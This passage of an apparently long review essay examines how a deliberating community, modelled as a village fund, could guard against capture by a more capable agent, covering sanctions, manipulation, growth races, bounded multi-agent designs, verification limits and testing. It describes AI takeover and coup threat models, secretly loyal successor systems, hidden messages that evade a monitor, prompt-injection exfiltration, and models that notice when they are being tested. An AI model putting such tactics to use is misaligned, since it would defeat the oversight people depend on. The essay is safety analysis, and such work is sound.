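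Another approach is to make rule-breaking unprofitable, whatever the participants want. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes this because AI agents that each behave well alone may still learn to collude when they interact. It puts the rules in a *governance graph* outside the agents. The graph lists the positions an agent can occupy, such as active, warned, fined or suspended, and what moves it from one to another. A monitor called the Oracle checks public records for violations, and a Controller imposes the penalties. An agent can work its way back from suspension, but the graph stays fixed while the agents are running.

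If an agent's payoff without the institution is $u_i$, its payoff under the institution is

$$u_i^I = u_i - S_i$$

where $S_i$ is the sanction for breaking the rules. If the sanction is larger than the most that any agent could gain by breaking them, no agent has a reason to do so by itself. A penalty of 30 coins therefore deters a newcomer who could gain 20 by forging a survey. But this assumes that the Oracle always catches her. If it catches her half the time, the expected penalty is only 15 coins, and the sanction would have to exceed 40 to deter her.

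Pierucci and colleagues claim that their approach makes large groups easier to check. With 19 participants there are 171 pairs that might interact badly, but the designers have to verify the graph only once, however many agents join, and then track 19 positions. This would be a considerable advantage if the graph made all harmful cooperation unprofitable, but their proof covers only agents that deviate one at a time. Ten participants who break the rules together could gain more than any of them could alone, and might share enough of that gain to cover the penalties. The Oracle also relies on public records, although Pierucci and colleagues warn that agents can hide messages inside harmless-looking text.

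If the newcomer is trying to take over the institution, sanctions have to deter her before she controls the Controller, because afterwards nobody can fine or suspend her. When the prize is permanent control of the fund, even the largest fine she can pay may be too small. Suspending her early could work, but only if the Oracle recognises the attempt. Institutional sanctions therefore look much better suited to repeated small violations, such as price-fixing, than to a single takeover attempt.

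### Keeping corrections out

Requiring every guardian to approve a change seems safest, but it also makes mistakes harder to fix. Suppose each guardian has a 10% chance of approving a harmful change and a 10% chance of rejecting a good one.

| Who must approve a change | Chance that a harmful change passes | Chance that a good change fails |
|---|---|---|
| One guardian | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Three of five independent guardians | 0.0086 | 0.0086 |
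| All five independent guardians | 0.00001 | 0.41 |
| All five identical copies | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Unanimity reduces the chance of approving a given harmful change to one in 100,000, but it blocks about two good changes in every five. A majority looks better if corrections are common or the founding rules are likely to contain serious mistakes, while unanimity looks better if a single harmful change could be permanent.

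The table's results for corrections are probably too optimistic, because the guardians learned what to protect from the founders. Five otherwise different guardians might all reject a proposal to protect quiet mornings if the founders forgot about them. Restarting the original guardian makes corrections even harder. Ngo's medieval believer, restored to his earlier state and asked to judge his later self, would conclude that someone had corrupted him. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can block changes from learning and reflection as well as unwanted drift. An institution could even stop doing philosophy to avoid drift, and so keep incoherent values indefinitely.

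A coalition can also decay if it never reorganises. Ngo points to Robin Hanson's work on organisational rot, in which the divisions between an organisation's parts break down and it becomes increasingly dysfunctional. Letting many subagents weigh in on every decision makes this more likely. Giving each a clear area of responsibility and restructuring them from time to time would help. But members have little reason to trust a restructuring imposed from above, and in the village the newcomer might design it.

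Finnveden and colleagues think it could be good for an institution to resist every change except those from a few approved sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. This is probably the best compromise available. It stops a newcomer from rewriting the rules directly, while still allowing the households to correct them. But she would then target the approved sources, by creating voters or steering the reflection, so the process would still depend on the protections around those sources.

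The village could also apply different rules to different changes. A majority could approve a new way of dividing the fund for one year, since a mistake would be easy to reverse. Anything that made later changes harder, such as giving one member control of the voting rule, could require unanimity. Finnveden and colleagues mention a similar principle, suggested by Toby Ord in *The Precipice*, that the only thing to lock in is a commitment to minimise lock-in. Such a rule favours corrections over permanent control by anyone, including the founders. The village would still need guardians who can recognise when a change that looks reversible isn't, because a clever newcomer would try to make her proposals look temporary.

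## When the new agent is stronger than the process

To judge whether a proposal is really temporary, a guardian has to understand it about as well as the newcomer who wrote it. Most other safeguards also need someone who can roughly match her ability. Somebody has to notice when she forges a survey, keep her out of the treasurer's office, and recognise her copies when they ask for votes. Safeguards that work when she is as capable as an ordinary villager may fail when she is more capable than the whole village. A process that runs long enough will probably face an agent like that, and it might even create one.

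### An AI inside the deliberation

Christiano's formalization starts with only a modelled person and an AI outside (the outer AI) whose goal depends on that person's reflection. In the LessWrong thread *Formalizing value extrapolation*, he says that the person would probably begin by making himself a pleasant place to work and a community to work with. His colleagues might be copies of himself, simulations of other people's brains, or people from simulated worlds like Earth. These deliberators may eventually want help from something smarter than they are, and they have enough computing power to build it. Whoever controls the deliberation controls the outer AI's goal, so a hostile AI inside the deliberation could take control of everything at once.

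One commenter thinks that the first person would already have too much to do. He would have to recreate other people, organise them to be productive, and stop everyone's values from drifting, including his own. Another points out that the proposal assumes the deliberators would learn to build a safe AI without accidentally building an unsafe one first. Unlimited time helps them be careful, but it also gives them more chances to make a fatal mistake. For example, if the chance of a fatal accident were 0.1 percent each year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one in a thousand years would be 63 percent.

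The deliberators could also capture the process themselves. A third commenter asks what would happen if they concluded that selfishness is the right morality. They might then tell the outer AI to serve the simulated people instead of the people who built it.

The outer AI could also influence the deliberators without sending them anything. In Christiano's version, the deliberation produces a number that serves as the outer AI's score, and the AI tries to maximize it. Suppose the deliberators plan to give the top score only if the AI cures most diseases, and they simulate the AI to predict what it will do. The AI could adopt a policy of doing nothing unless a token effort would earn the top score. When the deliberators discover this policy, they might give the top score for a token effort because they would rather have that than nothing.

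Vladimir Nesov, another participant in the thread, replies that the AI has no control over a program that takes no input from it. He calls this a "reverse AI box problem" because the people are inside the box and must avoid letting the AI in, rather than confining a dangerous AI that might talk its way out. He therefore advises that the deliberation take no input from the outer AI and output its result blindly. He thinks running the outer AI inside the deliberation is dangerous for the same reason as running any other unfriendly AI there.

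This is good advice, because an AI's threats can't influence people who never look at what it is threatening. But only the deliberators can enforce the rule, and they may have good reasons to stop enforcing it. The reply to Nesov is that his rule is a safety heuristic, which the deliberators might discard or modify once they are powerful enough. For example, they could simulate part of the outer AI to see how it would behave under each goal they were considering. Christiano's design allows this, and even lets them watch the AI reasoning about *them*. Another comment in the thread adds that they will let the AI in once they are powerful enough, because that is how they control it. Nesov still thinks that the outer AI may control how high its score is but shouldn't control the people who define what the score measures.

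If the deliberators relax the rule, they have to judge correctly when they are powerful enough, and overconfident deliberators will relax it too early. A commenter in *An argument against indirect normativity* says an AI would need a "no-blackmail equilibrium" to resist blackmail from a distance, and adds that nobody yet knew how to describe one. Deliberators who simulate a powerful AI seem to need something similar.

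A more cautious approach would let in conclusions but not the agents that reached them. In one proposal, several copies of a deliberator explore a risky line of thought in a locked room. A supervising copy reads their conclusion only if they all pass a lie-detector test while saying that they found no dangerous ideas. The test would catch a copy that knew something had gone wrong, but a copy that had been completely persuaded by a dangerous idea would sincerely deny that it was dangerous, and would pass.

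### Recognising manipulation

A skilled manipulator may never say anything that looks suspicious. Armstrong lists some ways a capable agent could manipulate people just by asking questions. It could choose whom to ask, wait until they were tired or particularly alert, or use a word in a slightly different sense from theirs. It could also choose between hypothetical cases that are formally similar but provoke different reactions. In the trolley problem, people respond differently to pulling a lever that diverts a train onto one person than to pushing someone in front of it. An agent that wanted the villagers to approve of sacrificing one household for the others could ask about the lever and generalise from their answers.

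In an exchange with Wei Dai, Christiano says recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as producing one. His clearest case is an attacker who generates many messages and sends the one she expects to work best. To choose it, she has to predict how each message would affect her target, and an equally sophisticated defender can make the same prediction.

An attacker can't expect to push the defender's conclusions in a direction of her choosing if the defender has all the information she has. Suppose the village's system assigns a 30 percent probability to the households wanting a casino after careful reflection. Normally, households say yes 90 percent of the time if they would want one and 10 percent of the time if they would not. The newcomer has a message that raises these figures to 95 and 85 percent, and she sends it just before the system asks. The households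 now say yes 88 percent of the time.

| | Estimate after "yes" | Estimate after "no" | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| System that knows what the message does | 32% | 13% | 30% |
| System that assumes a normal conversation | 79% | 5% | 70% |

The informed system's beliefs can't be shifted on average, though it also learns very little from asking. The uninformed system goes from doubting that the households want a casino to thinking they probably do. So if Christiano is right, a guard almost as sophisticated as the newcomer may catch her clumsier messages, but she can choose one whose effects it fails to predict. He had earlier argued that judging a described plan is easier than inventing a deception. The two claims are compatible because the newcomer can send a message without describing the plan behind it.

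Even a defender as capable as the attacker may need time to tell manipulation from honest argument. In Christiano's example, the attacker thinks of several things a person might naturally say and picks the one that most favours her conclusion. Each message is ordinary on its own. But if she always picks the most favourable of eight, her messages will on average be more favourable than about 89 percent of what an honest speaker would have said. An honest speaker has less than a one in a million chance of averaging that high over ten messages. The defender can only make this calculation if he knows what an honest speaker would have said, because an honest speaker will sound just as one-sided if the honest arguments happen to favour the casino.

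Dai thinks this is the main problem when people discuss philosophy or what they ought to value. An attacker could ask her AI to hold a normal-looking conversation with someone and gradually convert him to her ideology. The AI might rely on a philosophical mistake that neither he nor his own AI can detect, because nobody has worked out which kinds of philosophical reasoning are reliable. Dai considers a filter that flags anything an uncorrupted speaker would be unlikely to say. Such a filter would also flag honest people who changed their minds in a surprising direction, so its predictions would start to determine how moral views could develop. If the filter was bad, people might be unable to fix it, since they couldn't tell a colleague's suggested improvement from an attack.

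Christiano would rather look at what a message does than estimate who wrote it, and he expects filters to be only a small part of the defence. Reputation and legal liability could discourage manipulation too. These seem useful to a weaker guard because it can sometimes recognise damage afterwards that it couldn't have predicted. They don't help much if the first serious damage is the newcomer gaining control of the courts.

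### Small steps and the balance of power

People could try to keep up with newcomers by becoming wiser themselves. In a discussion of the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay on idealized values, Christiano recommends doing this in small steps, with the people at each stage approving the next one. He also says this procedure isn't neutral. Everyday life shows that the early steps can fundamentally change the balance of power in a group.

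Suppose ten of a village's hundred households accept a treatment that lets them think ten times as fast, and a household's influence on discussions is proportional to the number of arguments it produces. Their combined share of the influence rises from 10 percent to about 53 percent, so they can decide what the next treatment does and who gets it. Everyone might have approved the first treatment, and the ten households might be honest, but the village now contains a bloc that could capture the process. Christiano thinks something similar can happen inside one person, since each step may favour some of her conflicting desires over others.

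### How long the guards have

A weaker guard might still win if it acts before the newcomer becomes too strong. As an illustration, suppose her share of influence starts at $s$, doubles every $T$, and becomes impossible to reverse at a critical level $c$. The process has to detect her and finish responding before she gets there:

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{respond}} < T \log_2\left(\frac{c}{s}\right)$$

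If $s$ is 1 percent and $c$ is 50 percent, the right-hand side is about 5.6 doublings. With a doubling time of one year, the village has more than five years. With a doubling time of two months, it has about eleven months, so a yearly audit could miss her entire rise.

Starting her with less influence helps little, because halving $s$ gains the village only one more doubling. Noticing her late hurts the village much more than halving $s$ helps it. If the village notices her only when she has 10 percent of the influence, it has 2.3 doublings left to agree on a response and carry it out, and by then she may have enough influence to slow the discussion.

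Her share of influence can't double forever, because it can't exceed 100 percent. If her resources instead double relative to everyone else's combined, she needs about 6.6 doublings to go from 1 percent to half. The more worrying errors are those that underestimate her growth. A newcomer who improves herself may grow faster as she grows. If each doubling takes 20 percent less time than the one before, five doublings take $3.4T$ instead of $5T$. She could also jump past the critical level in one step by copying herself or winning a vote on the rules.

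Differences in thinking speed make this worse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how small groups could use AI to seize power, considers future systems that do a month's or a year's thinking in one day. If a human council takes a week to call a meeting, a newcomer that does a month's thinking each day can do seven months' thinking to prepare.

### Keeping every part weak

The most direct answer is never to let a part become stronger than the guards. *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, by Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, proposes building AI systems from many specialised agents and limiting what each can do. Each agent gets a narrow job, a list of tools it may use, and access only to the data it needs. The village could have one agent to read surveys, another to draft budgets, and a third to make payments, and keep records of everything that passes between them.

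The best argument for this approach is that it doesn't require anyone to recognise a brilliant manipulator, because the system shouldn't contain one. Harm usually requires a combination of capabilities and permissions, which designers can keep apart. Hyland and colleagues suggest separating knowledge from authority, planning from execution, and proposal from approval. For example, they wouldn't give one business assistant access to private data, untrusted web pages and unrestricted outside communication, since someone could plant instructions on a web page that make it send the data out. It is also easier to check that a budget agent only drafts budgets than to check the intentions of a general-purpose mind.

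Somebody has to coordinate the parts, and Hyland and colleagues acknowledge that a coordinator with all the information and authority would be the powerful agent the design was supposed to avoid. They suggest using several coordinators that have narrow mandates and check one another, with humans stepping in for safety-critical decisions. They also admit that groups of limited agents can behave in ways that are hard to predict from their members' behaviour.

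In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano argues that AI systems may effectively coordinate to disempower people, so that many fail at once. Suppose no agent in the village may hold more than 5 percent of the influence. Ten agents with the same hidden goal could still hold 50 percent together. Because limiting each agent's influence doesn't limit what the agents can do together, designers need separate evidence that they won't all fail in the same way.

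Keeping the parts weak also conflicts with the job of a process like CEV, so weak parts look more suitable for running a village fund than for deciding what a civilization should value. Hyland and colleagues concede that strategic planning and open-ended research may be hard to divide into narrow tasks, and working out what humanity would want on reflection is about as open-ended as research gets. The same conflict appears in Christiano's formalization. He is willing to stop a computation after, say, a million years, in case the person accidentally starts one that never ends. But he ultimately wants the person to be able to run arbitrarily large computations, which rules out any fixed limit.

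### Letting the guards grow first

If the village can't keep newcomers weak, it could make the guards strong before any newcomer arrives. This head start might be enough, according to Christiano's strategy-stealing argument. Suppose the guards have 99 percent of the resources and the newcomer has 1 percent. The guards can split into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the newcomer, and each group can gain influence the same way she does. On average, the guards should keep 99 percent of the total. They could do better by cooperating to shut her down.

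This depends on the guards being able to copy whatever she does. Dai doubts they can, because a system that serves complicated human values is likely to take more work to design and maintain, and a human controller or a process for extrapolating values gives attackers another target. There are also strategies that a guard shouldn't copy. If she gains support by manipulating the households, guards that do the same will damage what they are meant to protect.

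A disadvantage in growth gradually uses up a head start. If the guards begin $L$ times as strong as the newcomer and double every $T_g$, while she doubles every $T_n$, which is shorter, she catches up after

$$\frac{\log_2 L}{1/T_n - 1/T_g}$$

If the guards start eight times as strong as a newcomer and double in strength every six months, while the newcomer doubles every four, the guards would stay ahead for three years. That could be long enough to stop the newcomer, if the guards know they need to.

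Strong guards may also pose the same danger as a strong newcomer. Forethought describes how the head of an AI company could order its AI workforce to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him. That generation could do the same to the one after it, until secretly loyal systems ran the army. In the village, a newcomer who corrupted one generation of guards could likewise extend her influence to later, stronger generations. Forethought expects such loyalties to be especially hard to detect when the developers have far better technology than the people who check their work. Proofs about successors might eventually help, but without them, stronger guards could also do more damage.

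It is still better for the village to grow early than late. Forethought wants safeguards in place by the time AI systems can meaningfully assist with a coup, and notes that a powerful leader could remove many of them while seizing power. The village should therefore build safeguards that no single person can remove, and do so before anyone is in a position to object.

### Shielding the deliberation

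A third approach is to accept that some agents will become very powerful, but try to stop their power from affecting what people decide to value. Christiano calls this decoupling deliberation from competition. For example, Alice and Bob might compete for land, money and military strength while also wanting to work out how they should live. They could pause the competition until they finish thinking, but they would have to give up any economic development that might favour one of them later. Instead, each could have an AI that competes on their behalf and keeps them safe. Once they know what they want, they can tell their AIs how to use what the AIs have gained.

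This would remove much of the pressure to hurry. People wouldn't have to hand their thinking to an untrustworthy AI just because a rival had done so, and they could change themselves slowly. A newcomer might win most of the land without gaining any say over what the households conclude about their own lives. But this approach also relies on strong guards, because the households need AI systems that can protect them from her.

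Persuasion is the hardest thing to keep out, because people need to learn from one another's arguments and experience when they deliberate. Any conversation that lets Alice learn from Bob also lets him mislead her. Christiano considers having them deliberate separately, perhaps for a very long time, but then either could return as an adversary. He doesn't expect anyone to separate deliberation from competition completely. The shield can also fail when an AI doesn't know what its owner wants in an unfamiliar situation and has to ask her, which brings the conflict back into her deliberation.

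Human institutions offer another reason for caution. Shapiro (2017), in *Collusion in Restraint of Democracy*, argues that people with intense preferences and abundant resources easily hijack institutions designed to encourage deliberation, and use them to bargain for what they want. He is writing about ordinary politics, where rich participants bring their wealth with them, so his argument applies less to a process that really did keep wealth out. But a newcomer with unusual patience and skill might have a similar advantage even without money.

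Christiano himself worries about removing the pressure of competition. A community with terrible habits of reasoning normally loses influence to communities that understand the world better, but if its share is guaranteed, it can go on making the same mistakes indefinitely. He also gives the example of a careless person who will inevitably build a misaligned AI or drive himself insane if he deliberates for long enough. Protecting this person from outsiders doesn't protect him from an AI he builds himself.

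How bad this is remains very uncertain. Christiano guesses that failures of deliberation might eliminate about 20 percent of the future's potential value. He attributes half of that to fairly easy mistakes, which the wisest people alive could avoid, and half to hard ones. Dai thinks the loss could easily exceed 50 percent, partly because societies might have learned to reason well only under competitive pressure. Neither has much data, though Dai points to recent declines in the quality of political argument, and Christiano sees little evidence that such declines tend to become permanent.

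### Giving newcomers a reason to want guards

The remaining possibility is that the new agent could defeat the process's safeguards but prefers not to. A process that has learned a preference against takeover can protect itself only if it is able to act on that preference. A new agent that shares the preference would add its own strength to the defence.

Forethought makes a version of this case for human leaders. Behind a veil of ignorance, where nobody knows who will end up with the power, even the most powerful people have good reason to support strong protections against coups. Suppose ten equally placed contenders each value total control at 100, a fair share at 40, and being shut out at 0. Without protections, one of them takes over at random, so each expects $0.1 \times 100 = 10$. With protections, each gets a fair share, worth 40, so all ten should vote for the protections.

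The agreement becomes harder to reach as the likely winner becomes clearer. In this example, a contender prefers no guards once her chance of winning exceeds 40 percent. Once a newcomer is clearly stronger than the process, its members can no longer bargain with her from behind the veil. An agreement made earlier can last only if something other than uncertainty holds her to it.

Christiano suggests a strange way to restore the uncertainty. If Alice wins, she could simulate what Bob would have done had he won instead, carefully enough that she cannot tell whether she is the real winner or part of a simulation that Bob is running to decide how to treat her. Alice and the simulated Bob could then negotiate fairly. But Alice has to choose to run this simulation after she has won, so the method is most useful for winners who already wanted to be fair.

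The formalization of indirect normativity suggests a less fragile motive. In *Formalizing value extrapolation*, a commenter describes the arrangement as a trade. The outer AI cares only about the number that the deliberation produces, and it controls our world, which the deliberators care about but can affect only through that number. The AI therefore gives them a good world in exchange for a high number. On this view, a very powerful agent has a reason to serve weaker ones because they control the only thing it wants and it can't take it by force.

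It is also a reason to influence them, which is why Nesov wanted the deliberation to take no input. The trade works only if the AI has this goal and can't find an easier way to satisfy it. Designers could instead try to make newcomers care directly about the guards, but they would then have to check that a mind much stronger than their own does care about them and isn't pretending.

### Choosing between the answers

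The four approaches suit different stages. Limits on parts work best while the guards are still stronger than everything they limit, and agreements work best while nobody knows who will win. A village that expects powerful newcomers should therefore set limits and make agreements early. Shielded deliberation becomes more valuable later, when competition is too fast for people to follow, but it needs guards that can maintain the shield.

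Keeping every part of the village weak also conflicts with having guards strong enough to defeat any newcomer from outside, because the guards are parts too. If the village limits its own agents while a neighbouring village doesn't, the neighbour may produce the agent that captures both. If it removes the limits from its guards, it has to trust them with as much power as it feared the newcomer would gain. Limits on every village's agents would avoid this choice, but only if the villages can agree on them and detect cheating before the fastest-growing agent becomes too strong to stop.

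## How one could verify that a guard works

Limits on every village's agents would require inspectors who can tell whether the limits are working. Each of the other guards also depends on certain conditions, and the households will want evidence that those conditions hold before they stake the common fund on that guard. Suppose they choose a gate, a program that reviews every proposed change to the village's system and rejects any that would let one agent capture it.

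### Four separate claims

Anyone who says that the gate works is making four claims:

1. The definition of capture is right. If the gate counts only a transfer of votes as capture, it will pass a change that lets the newcomer write all the households' news.
2. The design prevents capture, so defined. A gate that judges changes one at a time may approve ten that are harmless separately but together give her the voting rule.
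3. The system that the village built follows the design. The programmers may have left in a test account that skips the review.
4. Its successors will prevent capture too. The gate may approve a faster version of itself that has looser standards.

If the households are 95 percent sure of each of the four claims, given the ones before it, they should be $0.95^4$, or about 81 percent, sure that the gate works. A proof that made them certain about the design would raise this only to about 86 percent. Most of the mathematics about guards concerns the design (the bounds for Cohen's asking imitator are an example), and such a proof leaves the other three claims as uncertain as before.

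Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, ask for a formal understanding of precisely what problem a system should solve and why that system will solve it. They think people can work on the problem statement before anyone builds a machine smarter than humans. For capture, even stating the problem is hard, because people disagree about what the households would want on reflection. Nobody can prove that a definition of capture is right. People can only check it against their own judgement on cases like the honest harbour and the popular adviser, and a newcomer will look for cases that nobody checked.

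Soares and Fallenstein also give an example of a built system that differed from everyone's model of it. A genetic algorithm (a program that improves designs through variation and selection) had to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. It used tracks on the motherboard as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. It would not have found this solution on a simulated board that had only the features that seemed relevant, so even a correct proof about the simulated board could have failed to account for the radio.

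### What undecidability rules out

Some results in computer science seem to make verification hopeless. The oldest, known as the halting problem, is that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. Suppose a checker could determine, for any program, whether it would ever hand the fund to the newcomer. For any program $X$, we could write a new program that runs $X$ in isolation and then hands her the fund. The new program hands over the fund exactly when $X$ stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

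Rice's theorem shows that no method can decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) includes a similar proof. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, conclude that no method can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned.

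Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, give a version that fits the village's gate almost exactly. Their gate always has to reach a decision, and a proposed update can contain a copy of the gate's code. The newcomer can therefore write an update $q$ that first works out what the gate will decide about $q$, and then behaves as follows:

$$q \text{ is } \begin{cases} \text{harmful} & \text{if the gate accepts } q \\ \text{an improvement} & \text{if the gate rejects } q \end{cases}$$

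Whatever the gate decides is wrong. Letting it choose randomly doesn't help, because no gate can keep its chance of error to a third or less on every update. Even the easier task of finding any one improvement in a list of proposals is impossible for a program, including one that can read the code that generates the list.

However, approving a capture is worse than rejecting an improvement. When the gate rejects $q$, the village loses one improvement and keeps its fund. A gate that rejected everything would never approve a capture. This is consistent with Moser and colleagues' theorem, which rules out only a gate that is perfectly safe *and* accepts every real improvement. The village can accept this limit if it misses few improvements, though some of those may be corrections that the households badly need.

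The theorems also rule out only a method that works for *all* programs, and the village needs to verify just the one it uses. A programmer can prove, for example, that a program that counts a hundred ballots in a fixed loop never counts a ballot twice. Melo and colleagues similarly want developers to guarantee alignment through a system's architecture instead of checking an arbitrary model afterwards, and to require that the system always stops after finitely many steps. Stopping doesn't make a system safe, but it removes one source of undecidability. The gate could likewise accept only updates that come with a proof of safety, and reject the rest without checking whether they are safe. But nobody knows how to write a system that understands what people want in a way that makes such proofs possible.

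Another way out is to limit the evaluation. Moser and colleagues show that if the gate runs each proposal on a finite list for a fixed number of steps, it can find a proposal that improves the score within those steps whenever there is one. But they also construct a chain of updates in which this limited score rises every time while the true score falls. Suppose the gate simulates one year of village business, and the newcomer keeps proposing ways to skip maintenance. Each proposal adds 10 coins in the first year and costs 30 coins later. After twenty approvals, the village is 200 coins better off by the gate's measure and 400 coins worse off overall. The problem isn't only theoretical, since *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* cites experiments in which automatic metrics lost their validity as the systems and the metrics evolved together.

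An agent's proofs about the outside world have a further weakness because they start from assumed probabilities, including the probability that the agent's memory is accurate. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) therefore argues that these proofs are no more reliable than statistics. For example, if a proof that nobody can open the ballot box assumes that the lock is sound, the village should trust the proof about as much as it trusts the lock.

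### Why a prover has trouble trusting its successor

Suppose the village's system acts only when it has proved an action safe. It reasons in a formal system $S$, a fixed set of axioms and rules that includes ordinary arithmetic. It now tries to build a more intelligent successor with the same axioms and the same standard of proof. It faces the *Löbian obstacle*, which Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in 2013, even though this seems like the easiest possible case for trust. Let $\Box A$ mean "$S$ can prove $A$".

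1. The successor will take an action $b$ only if it has proved in $S$ that $b$ is safe.
2. So for any action it takes, $\Box\,\text{Safe}(b)$ is true.
3. To approve the successor, the present system has to get from there to $\text{Safe}(b)$, which requires $\Box\,\text{Safe}(b) \to \text{Safe}(b)$.
4. By Löb's theorem, if $S$ is consistent it can prove $\Box A \to A$ only when it can already prove $A$.

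The system would therefore have to prove in advance that each of its successor's actions is safe. Soares and Fallenstein explain that if the system could check what its successor would do in every situation, the successor wouldn't be any smarter, which would defeat the purpose of building it. They call this the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge. A programmer might verify that a military drone obeys its rules of engagement, but an artificial general running a whole war will do things that nobody listed beforehand.

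The proof of Löb's theorem is short. Suppose that $S$ proves $\Box A \to A$. Using a standard trick for self-reference, we can write a sentence $L$ that is equivalent to "if $S$ can prove $L$, then $A$". If $S$ can prove $L$, it can also prove the equivalent sentence $\Box L \to A$. It can prove $\Box L$ too, because checking a proof is mechanical. It can therefore prove $A$, and then $A$ is true by our assumption. All of this reasoning can take place inside $S$, so $S$ proves $\Box L \to A$. Since this is equivalent to $L$, $S$ also proves $L$, and therefore $\Box L$, and therefore $A$.

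Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, illustrates the odd consequences with a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems from the machine's own axioms. The assistant reports that it has proved the sentence that would license some action. The machine knows that the assistant reasons correctly within those axioms, but it can't act until it has obtained the proof and checked every line, even though it already knows the check will succeed. The same problem arises with the machine's own reasoning. It may have a short proof that a long proof exists and still be unable to act, because the long one would take too many steps to write out.

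Letting the machine act on "$S$ can prove $A$" as well as on $A$ solves the problem with the assistant, but Weaver points out that it fails in other cases. The machine might prove that for every day $n$ it can prove the fund safe on day $n$, without being able to prove that the fund is safe on *every* day. His remedy adds the notion of assertibility, where a sentence is assertible if, roughly, it has a perfect rational justification. The enlarged system can prove that all of its theorems are assertible, and it proves no false sentences of arithmetic if the original axioms are true. But it can't in general infer "true" from "assertible", so the designers have to decide that assertibility is good enough to act on.

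There are several other partial remedies:

- A system can prove that a *weaker* set of axioms is sound, so each agent can trust a successor that reasons with less. An agent that starts with a hundred levels to spare can have a hundred generations of successors, and each is worse at mathematics than its parent.
- Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical constructions in which trust never runs out, but the agents in them have strange beliefs. In one, every agent believes that a standard theory of mathematics is inconsistent.
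- *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that the usual logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reflect on themselves, and offers two replacements that avoid this.
- *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) gives up exact self-verification and demands only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

Giving up certainty might help more. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) starts from Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for agents that reason with probabilities. Soares and Fallenstein are less optimistic, because many of the same obstacles had reappeared in early probabilistic logics. Demski and colleagues define trust as not wanting to modify another agent when given the chance, and sketch proofs that certain agents trust their later selves. These agents maximise expected utility by choosing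 the response they would have wanted to commit to beforehand. In the best result, the agent only needs to know how its later self will decide, not what it will do.

The assumptions are strong. Each self-modification can change the response to only one situation, and the world must not reward agents for how they think, only for what they do. A newcomer who offers to double the fund if the system rewrites itself would break the second condition. The agent must also value its later choice at least as highly as if it already knew which option was best. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They expect even the improved theorems they hope for to be "woefully unrealistic".

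An agent can also trust its successors too easily. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes the *procrastination paradox*, in which agents that trust their future selves without a reason put a task off forever because they can always do it later. The village's system could likewise postpone the newcomer's audit every year.

Proof is worth demanding, even though people trust one another without it, because a tiny risk of disabling the gate adds up if a system modifies itself often enough, just as the deliberators' yearly risk of a fatal accident adds up over time. The village could avoid much of the problem by keeping the gate fixed and letting only people replace it. This suits a village fund better than it suits CEV, which may rewrite itself completely.

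### Ten thousand trials without a failure

If proof is out of reach, the village can test. Say that the gate fails with probability $p$ on each trial, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, we set this chance to 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

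The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is nearly −3. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 10,000 trials without a failure, the village can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is at most about 0.03 percent.

That is good enough if failures do little harm. But if the newcomer makes ten attempts a day, she would succeed about once a year at a failure rate of 0.03 percent, and one success may be permanent. To bring the bound down to one in a million, the village would need about three million trials without a failure.

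The trials also have to be independent. If the gate always responds to a given scenario in the same way, running 100 scenarios 100 times each gives only 100 independent trials, so the bound is 3 percent.

The biggest problem is that the trials may not include the case that matters. Suppose one decision in a million would give the newcomer real control, and she behaves perfectly on all the others. Ten thousand random decisions have only a 1 percent chance of including one that would expose her. She can choose when to fail, as a malign hypothesis can. Demski and Garrabrant describe such a failure as an error "carefully placed to do the most damage".

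The village can't safely test what she would do with decisive power, because the testers would have to give it to her, and nobody could end the test if she failed. If they give her fake power instead, they learn only what she does when she has fake power, or when she thinks her power might be fake. Some language models can already recognise when people are testing them. The testers could rehearse the handover many times so that she never knew which one was real, but if she had any way to tell them apart, she could wait for the real one.

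It is hard to know how long a guard must behave well before its testers can be sure it works. Demski and Garrabrant consider a very simple version of this problem, in which a program is supposed to print only 1s, a single 0 would be a disaster, and nobody can read the code. Among programs of a given length that eventually print a 0, one waits the longest. As the length increases, this longest wait grows faster than any function a computer can calculate, so no formula can tell the testers how many 1s would be enough in every case. Testers can be more confident about short programs, which have less room for a hidden exception, but modern AI systems are enormous.

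Tests are still worth running even though they can't prove that a guard works, because a single failure can show that it doesn't. They can also check the conditions that a guard relies on, such as whether an auditor catches forged surveys. The village can also test the gate against newcomers of increasing strength. If the failure rate climbs from 0.1 to 0.4 to 1.6 percent as they get stronger, that is a clear warning that the gate may fail more often against newcomers too dangerous to test. A constant failure rate would be encouraging, but it could still rise with stronger newcomers.

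### Tests of stability in language models

A few researchers have tried to test directly whether AI systems would keep their values on reflection. In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) worried that learning to reconsider failing plans, which an agent must do to work on long tasks, might undermine its alignment. If the habit is general enough, the agent may also reconsider its highest goals, and it will drop them if they don't hold up. The researchers ran three experiments on OpenAI models.

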